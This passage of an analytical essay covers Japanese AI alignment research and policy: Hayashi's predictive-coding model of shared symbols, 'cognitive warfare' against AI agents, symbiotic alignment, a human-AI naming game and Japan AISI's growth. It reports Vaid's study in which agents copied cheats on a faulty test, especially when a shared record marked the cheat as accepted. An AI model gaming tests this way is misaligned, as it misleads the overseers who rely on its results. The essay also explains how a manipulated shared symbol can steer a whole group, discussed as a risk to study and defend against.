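Hayashi adds a description of how beliefs change over time. He treats a belief as a particle that rolls downhill towards the most plausible value while random noise jostles it, a motion physicists describe with a Langevin equation. Hayashi and Sakamoto (2025), in *From Collective Predictive Coding to Human–AI Synergy*, justify this on the grounds that the particle's positions eventually settle into the same distribution that Bayes' rule would give. When the agents share a symbol, the equation gains a term that pulls each belief towards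 it, which Hayashi calls the control force.

An illustration with invented numbers shows how it works. Suppose an agent's own evidence points to the value $e$, the shared symbol stands at $w$, and the symbol pulls $k$ times as hard as the evidence. Apart from the noise, its belief $z$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = (e - z) + k\,(w - z)$$

and comes to rest at $(e + kw)/(1 + k)$. Take two agents whose evidence points to 0 and 10, a symbol at 5, and pulls of equal strength. The agents settle at 2.5 and 7.5, so the distance between them has halved. If someone moves the symbol to 20, they settle at 10 and 15. They are exactly as close to each other as before, but one now holds the highest value that either agent's evidence supported and the other is well beyond it. Anyone who measured only how well the agents agreed would notice nothing wrong.

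A stronger pull makes both effects larger. If the symbol pulls nine times as hard as the evidence, the agents settle at 4.5 and 5.5 when the symbol is at 5, and at 18 and 19 when it is at 20. So a group that coordinates better through its symbols is also easier to mislead through them.

Hayashi calls the mechanism a double-edged sword, because a shared representation could carry ethical norms, but someone who corrupted it could manipulate the whole group. He wants security, transparency and governance for whatever humans and AI share. The group has some protection because in CPC the agents also revise the symbol. If the symbol in the example kept moving to the average of the two beliefs, it would drift from 20 back to 5 once the manipulator stopped controlling it. The manipulator therefore has to keep the symbol at 20, which is easier for someone who runs the platform where everybody talks.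 Hayashi lists symbols that change over time among the problems he has yet to model.

### Election campaigns for AI agents

On 22 July 2025, Hayashi extended the idea at the dialogue about Yamakawa's manifesto. The theme was an "AI immune system", a decentralised network that would detect harmful AI activity and isolate it or shut it down. According to *The 2nd Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report*, Hayashi proposed that when people cannot physically shut down a group of AI agents, they might influence its beliefs through language, much as election campaigns influence voters. He called this "Cognitive Warfare against AI". Six weeks earlier, he had quoted Japan's digital minister, Masaaki Taira, as predicting that AI would handle both attack and defence in cognitive warfare.

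He warned at the same event that language can also implant false beliefs. This is a problem for his own proposal, because criminals or other AI systems could also sway any agents that people can sway with a good campaign. If the agents are far more capable than people, they will probably be better at campaigning too. Deceiving them may also make them distrust people. Yamakawa recognized this risk in 2024, when he floated the idea of making superintelligence believe that humanity had various kill switches but cautioned that such measures could destroy trust. A campaign that relied on true and checkable statements would avoid that problem, but it would work only on agents that cared about those facts.

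Kazuya Saginawa, a technology entrepreneur on the panel, asked who would decide which AI beliefs counted as deviant. Yamakawa replied that disputes about facts should settle as evidence accumulates, but disputes about values need rules that let different values coexist. CPC deals mainly with disputes about facts.

### Symbiotic alignment

Taniguchi, Hayashi and colleagues brought these ideas together in *Symbiotic Alignment via Collective Predictive Coding* (2026), posted in March and due to appear in the journal *Artificial Life*. They define symbiotic alignment as mutual adaptation between humans and AI. They mainly criticize reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a developer trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. They call this unilateral control and argue that it is poorly suited to harms that arise across a whole society. For example, a recommendation system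 might please each user and still divide them as a group.

In their alternative, many agents learn to earn their own rewards, but each also has a reason to keep the free energy of the whole group low. They argue that a population's beliefs could then settle into several stable clusters, rather than everybody coming to think alike, and they offer this as a mathematical account of plurality. Social mechanisms they call "gardeners" would build trust between people and AI systems.

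But two hostile camps that never speak to each other are also two stable clusters of belief. Counting clusters therefore can't distinguish a healthy plurality from the polarisation that Taniguchi, Hayashi and colleagues set out to prevent. They want worldviews to coexist through negotiation, so a test of their proposal would have to measure whether members of different clusters trust each other and can still change their minds. It is also unclear what would keep the clusters apart. At the July dialogue, Hayashi described simulations in which language models with opposing opinions tended to neutralise each other's views as they talked.

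Replacing one-way control with mutual adaptation also has a drawback, because an AI can then remove a disagreement by changing what people believe or want. Training on human feedback has many faults, but it at least aims to change only the model. Supporters of mutual adaptation answer that language models already affect how people write and make decisions. That is true, but it could equally be a reason to limit that influence.

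### A naming game between people and AI

The best experimental evidence comes from a study that Taniguchi himself co-wrote. In *Co-Creative Learning via Metropolis-Hastings Interaction between Humans and AI*, Okumura, Taniguchi and colleagues (2025) recruited 90 people online to play a naming game with a computer agent. They analysed the results of 69, after excluding people who were inactive or did not follow the instructions.

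Each pair had to sort ten pictures of notched circles into three categories. The person saw the pictures in grey and could judge size, angle and lightness, while the AI received only the colour values, which include lightness. Neither could sort the circles accurately alone. They took turns proposing a name (A, B or C) for a circle, 200 times in all, and the other player accepted or rejected it. Okumura and colleagues randomly assigned people to an AI that used the Metropolis–Hastings rule to decide whether to accept each name, one that always accepted, or one that always rejected. On their accuracy scale, 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

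| How the AI treated the person's proposals | People | Accuracy of the AI's names, start to end | Accuracy of the person's categories, start to end | Match between the AI's names and the combined evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighed each one | 26 | 0.06 to 0.61 | 0.44 to 0.49 | 0.77 |
| Always accepted | 20 | −0.04 to 0.47 | 0.39 to 0.47 | 0.72 |
| Always rejected | 23 | −0.06 to 0.40 | 0.34 to 0.32 | 0.47 |

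The AI that weighed proposals ended up with names that fit both players' combined evidence far better than those of the AI that always rejected proposals. People also behaved roughly as the theory predicts. On the fitted line, they accepted about 20% of the names the rule would never accept and about 85% of those it would always accept.

But an AI that rejects everything learns nothing from its partner, so it is a weak baseline. The more relevant comparison for symbiotic alignment is with the AI that always accepted, which Okumura and colleagues use to represent one-way teaching. The two-way AI scored higher on average, but the difference was not statistically significant on any measure. The groups were too small to show that the two methods are equally good, but the experiment gives little reason to prefer mutual adaptation to simple obedience.

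A more worrying result for the proposal is that the AI's private categories ended up about equally accurate in all three conditions, and only its use of the names differed. Okumura and colleagues expected this, since in CPC the shared symbol combines the evidence. In alignment, though, people want to know what is going on inside the system, and here the AI learned to use words more as its partner did while its own way of sorting the world stayed largely the same. Okumura and colleagues state that their experiment does not establish alignment of values or goals.

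### Shared beliefs and shared goals

Even if the naming game worked perfectly, the players might still want different things, as a poacher and a park ranger do when they agree exactly on where the elephants are. The equation for the group's free energy doesn't solve this problem, because each agent has its own rewards, $C^k$, and no term brings those rewards closer together. *Symbiotic Alignment via Collective Predictive Coding* partly addresses it by giving each agent a reason to stay coherent with the group. But a coherent group can still do harm, and somebody would have to build the motive for coherence into the agents, which looks a lot like the unilateral control that Taniguchi, Hayashi and colleagues criticise.

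Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found evidence that AI agents can pick up bad conduct from one another. He gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass, and told them not to cheat and to report any task they could not complete. In one experiment, he arranged agents in networks of 256, where each could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

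Vaid was not testing CPC, and his agents may have copied a neighbour's cheat because it showed them how to pass the test, not because they took it as a norm. But the label on the cheat also mattered. When a shared record marked a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too. Agents were much less likely to copy the same cheat when the record marked it as rejected. This closely resembles the example in which someone moves the symbol to 20. Every agent had read the rule against cheating, so they had the right norm in words, but the record led them away from it.

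Hayashi and his colleagues could reply that this is why alignment has to deal with groups. Only 7% of the agents cheated when they worked alone, so a developer who tested them one at a time would have missed most of the problem. Language could also reduce cheating. When honest agents in the networks posted warnings about the faulty test, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30% when the honest agents stayed silent. Hayashi had asked for this kind of protection for what agents share.

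The reply is a good one, but warnings worked much better before the cheat was marked as accepted in the record. In a separate experiment with teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when it was labelled as accepted. Control of the record therefore matters more than who speaks up. The choice of model matters too, since Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid thinks that differences in alignment training may partly explain this. If so, training individual models still achieves some of what symbiotic alignment would leave to the group. However, he tested only one Anthropic model, and he cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

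## What part Japan can take in AI alignment

How a company trains its models affects how well they behave, and the companies with the most capable models are not Japanese. In his Japanese-language talk of 7 June 2025, Hayashi argued that researchers in Japan could still contribute to alignment. Takahashi had made a more hopeful case for Japan a year earlier, on behalf of ALIGN. The Japanese government has since put much more money and effort into AI safety, so both arguments can be checked against what happened.

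### Hayashi's argument

Hayashi told his audience that people are building AGI in only two places, around San Francisco and between Beijing and Shanghai. He said Japan was not even in the race. He also thought only companies and governments that aim to build AGI take alignment seriously. Japan could not build AGI, so it concentrated on domestic AI governance and on gathering information from the United States.

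Most researchers elsewhere can't take part in AGI development either, and Hayashi expected them to move into newer fields, such as safety and the automation of research. He gave three signs of this: SB 1047, California's AI safety bill; Safeguarded AI, a programme of about ¥11 billion at the British agency ARIA; and Safe Superintelligence, the company Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI.

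Hayashi argued that these researchers can help without knowing how a model works inside. Before OpenAI released its o3 model, it invited outsiders to apply to test the model's safety. All the potential risks OpenAI cited came from the work of outside bodies, such as METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that test AI models, and the British government's AI Security Institute. Hayashi considers alignment research almost independent of the effort to make models more capable by enlarging them. If so, a country could do well in alignment research even if it is far behind in building larger models.

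He also warned that nobody can separate alignment from politics, because somebody has to say whose values count. He expected the United States and China to prioritize alignment with their own values.

The claim that only would-be AGI builders take alignment seriously doesn't fit the rest of the argument. ARIA, METR and the British institute take it seriously without trying to build AGI. Hayashi's example of a developer taking it seriously is OpenAI's Superalignment project, which OpenAI closed in May 2024. Sutskever is also an odd example of somebody shut out of AGI, since his company aims to build superintelligence. It is more plausible that a country without an AGI developer has less reason to think about alignment but can still choose to. Britain did, though Hayashi's map leaves out its advantage of having Google DeepMind's headquarters in London.

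Outsiders can contribute, but they depend on access to models. METR did not need to understand o3's internals, but it needed OpenAI's permission to use the model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that even the British institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. While that goodwill lasted, the institute found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. Hayashi also counts mechanistic interpretability among the nearly independent fields, but that work requires access to a model's internals. Japanese researchers can study models with published weights, but their findings may not hold for the strongest models if those are closed.

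### Takahashi's case for ALIGN

When Takahashi spoke in June 2024, he began with Japan's strengths: it is the only Asian member of the G7, has a prominent role in international AI governance, and has many researchers. He also thought that global governance needed geographical and cultural diversity. But he said Japan had paid little attention to long-term risks, such as autonomous weapons, biological attacks and cyberattacks that use AI, and AI that nobody can control. He called this a missed opportunity. Meanwhile, independent non-profits for AI safety were multiplying in the United States, Britain and Canada.

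Japan's diplomatic role is the easiest of these strengths to confirm. In 2023 Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process, in which the G7 agreed on principles and a code of conduct for advanced AI, and 56 countries and regions have since joined its group of supporters. Japan's large number of researchers matters only if some of them move into alignment. Diversity matters most if Hayashi is right about politics, because other countries would then have to offer their own answers to the question of whose values count.

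Takahashi's goal was to make alignment a normal part of Japanese research and policy within eighteen months, or by about the end of 2025. His slide reads "AI alignment/safety", which makes the goal easier to meet, since a government can do a great deal about safety without working on alignment. ALIGN's definition of alignment is also very broad. Takahashi argued that AI keeps changing and doesn't work in isolation, so he widened the definition to cover future AI as well as today's, and whole societies as well as single systems.

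| | Today's AI | More capable future AI |
|---|---|---|
| Single systems | Fit AI to what developers and users collectively want, and prevent harm and misuse | Control more autonomous AI and align its behaviour with human values |
| Whole societies | A harmonious society of people and AI | A harmonious society of people, AI and AGI |

Hayashi and Yamakawa were working on the bottom right part, asking whether a society that included superintelligence could be stable. The definition is so broad that almost any sensible AI policy counts as alignment under one of the left-hand headings. Takahashi complained that Japan neglected long-term risks, so the right-hand column is the better test of whether ALIGN got what it wanted.

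### Japan AISI and the target of 200 staff

The government set up Japan AISI in February 2024, inside a public agency for information technology. The institute published guides for companies on how to evaluate AI systems and attack them to find weaknesses. It also led joint testing within an international network of ten members.

The Cabinet Office said plainly in *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* ("Directions for strengthening AISI"), a plan of 7 April 2026, that Japan AISI could not build its own evaluation tools or run its own evaluations, and mostly used the work of national research institutes. It had produced only guides because it was short of people and money. It had 31 staff, some of whom also worked elsewhere, while its British counterpart had about 200 or more. Britain had started its institute with £100 million, roughly fifty times the ¥380 million that Japan AISI received in the supplementary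 budget for fiscal 2024.

On 19 December 2025, within days of ALIGN's deadline, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had already told ministers to aim for a staff of 200 at the institute, on a par with Britain. Four days later the cabinet adopted its first AI Basic Plan, promising to double the staff immediately, according to a Cabinet Office presentation of May 2026. The government also set aside ¥8.8 billion to strengthen the institute.

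The Cabinet Office's roadmap is slower than the prime minister's instruction suggests. It plans for 60 staff in fiscal 2026, which ends in March 2027, and 100 in fiscal 2028, but sets no date for 200. *Japan’s Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), which the cabinet adopted in July, again promises to expand the staff, but its section on governance gives no number. The presentation of May 2026 still listed 31 staff, and no later headcount appears to be public, so it is unclear whether the institute will reach 60 on time.

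Japan AISI has meanwhile gained some foreign partners. It signed agreements with Anthropic on 29 October 2025 and with OpenAI on 29 May 2026, according to its list of international activities. In October 2026, 30 people attended its first joint technical workshop with its South Korean counterpart, the news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026) reported.

According to the Cabinet Office's summary of their agreement, Japan AISI and Anthropic will share information about evaluation, develop tests together and exchange views on where AI is heading. The summary does not mention testing models before release, which the American institute's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI cover. A committee of Japan's ruling Liberal Democratic Party wants developers to commission such tests from Japan AISI too. Until they do, the institute will lack the kind of access that made outside work on o3 possible.

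### Whose values

Japan's most direct answer to Hayashi's political question is JAI-Trust, a project to build safety benchmarks (standard sets of tests) for generative AI. At a symposium in the summer of 2025, AI developers and researchers agreed that they needed such a project, and about 60 people attended its first meeting that autumn. Japan's National Institute of Informatics provided most of the money until the project moved under Japan AISI in fiscal 2026. Most participants are volunteers, and 122 of the active participants had joined the project's Slack workspace by May 2026.

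Satoshi Sekine, who leads the project and is a deputy director of Japan AISI, argues in *JAI-Trust* (2026) that no single organisation can impose a definition of safety. In his view, developers struggle to judge their own models honestly, and society must eventually agree on the standard. His position is close to Tan Zhi Xuan's view that AI should act in people's collective interests. But the project's participants come from companies, universities and government offices and do not represent the Japanese public as a whole, so people outside the project will still need to approve their standard.

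The government's other response is to build Japanese models. In her instructions of December 2025, Takaichi also called for trustworthy domestic foundation models (general-purpose models that others can adapt) for use in robots and other machines. Of the ¥502.7 billion AI budget for fiscal 2026, ¥387.3 billion is for such models, according to the Cabinet Office's *令和8年度ＡＩ関連予算について* ("On the AI budget for fiscal 2026"). That is 44 times the extra money for Japan AISI. In the second Basic Plan, the government also calls for AI based on Japan's culture and customs and warns against depending too much on any one country or company.

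A domestic model would give Japan a say in whose values an AI follows, but it would not solve the harder part of alignment, which is making the AI follow those values reliably. The AI could learn Japanese manners, for example, and still pursue the wrong goal.

These plans also don't put Japan in the race for AGI. In November 2026, Jiji Press' *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* reported that the government would declare its aim of becoming a leading AI nation behind the U.S. and China. The policy documents setting out this aim would also call for heavy investment in self-driving vehicles and in AI for machines. So the government accepts much of Hayashi's view of the field and is competing for third place. Even third place is ambitious, because private investment in AI in Japan was only $0.93 billion in 2024. According to *AISIへの期待* ("Expectations of AISI"), by the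 Cabinet Office official Saito (2026), that was less than a hundredth of the American figure and about a fifth of the British one.

### Present harms and long-term risks

Most of this work falls in the left-hand column of Takahashi's table. JAI-Trust's ten working groups cover topics including bias, false information, leaks of private data, attempts to get round a model's safeguards, and agriculture. One group covers security and AI agents, which could take it closer to long-term risks. Japan AISI has asked ministries to lend it 13 officials. Five would work on matters such as safety guidelines for healthcare, robotics and finance, and three would work on security. None of the 13 posts is for alignment research, though the institute is hiring researchers separately.

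The government has taken up some of the dangers on Takahashi's list of long-term risks. Japan AISI plans to test whether advanced models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Cyberattacks have become the government's most urgent concern. Jiji Press' *Japan Revises AI Policy Guidelines to Bolster Cybersecurity* (2026) linked the July revision of the Basic Plan to rapid advances such as Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding security flaws. These are mostly risks of misuse, in which an AI does what a malicious person wants. Preventing misuse would not stop an AI from pursuing goals nobody gave it.

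The government has done little about that problem. In April the Cabinet Office acknowledged that Japan AISI did not test whether models deliberately malfunction, steer people's opinions or contain hidden backdoors. Its roadmap includes the deployment of AGI as a future milestone, but the tests it lists alongside that milestone are for weapons, deepfakes and copyright infringement. The same document describes a fund of about ¥3 billion for alignment research, which the British and Canadian institutes announced in July 2025, but proposes no Japanese equivalent. It comes closest to alignment in a note about writing guidelines that AI systems themselves could read, as in Anthropic's "Constitutional AI", which trains a model on written principles.

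The government goes a little further in the July plan, warning of "large-scale failures caused by chains of malfunctions" and calling for technical standards for building control functions into AI models. The warning resembles Hayashi's concern with groups of agents, because a chain of failures can start even when each system passes its own tests. The plan also has a section on how people and AI can work together, which fits the lower-left part of Takahashi's table.

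The government's order of priorities is defensible. An institute that can't yet run its own tests can't test for loss of control either, and the computers and engineers it needs to study misuse would also help it study disobedient agents. But somebody has to decide to use them that way. Britain's institute has had the people and the computers for longer, and it still set up a separate fund for alignment.

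### Whether ALIGN made a difference

Japanese policy moved in the direction Takahashi wanted, but there is little sign that ALIGN caused the change. Kishida Fumio, then prime minister, ordered the creation of Japan AISI in December 2023, after a summit in Britain and half a year before Takahashi announced his goal. The Cabinet Office says the institute must grow because its British and American counterparts are larger and because criminals and spies have used Claude in cyberattacks.

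Japanese politicians have also heard about AGI from Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and one of the two researchers behind Legg-Hutter intelligence. The Liberal Democratic Party's *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026) ("AI White Paper 2.0") quotes him telling a party hearing that the changes so far were only the prelude to an enormous transformation of human society.

No ALIGN director is among the leaders of JAI-Trust. The Takahashi who runs its evaluation platform works at Kagoshima University and is not ALIGN's chair. The attendance list for the April 2026 meeting of the government's expert panel on AI strategy doesn't include any ALIGN directors either. Japan AISI's director, Akiko Murakami, has a seat on that panel.

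ALIGN does have contacts with these people. Murakami spoke at the forum it helped to organise in 2024, and RIKEN, where Takahashi runs a laboratory, is one of Japan AISI's five partner institutes. Takahashi also advised on the government's 2017 draft AI guidelines. An official may well have changed their mind after a conversation at an ALIGN event, but policy documents wouldn't show it. Japan AISI needs about 70 more people to reach its target for fiscal 2028. If some of them come from ALIGN's study groups and begin testing for loss of control, that would be firmer evidence of the network's influence.
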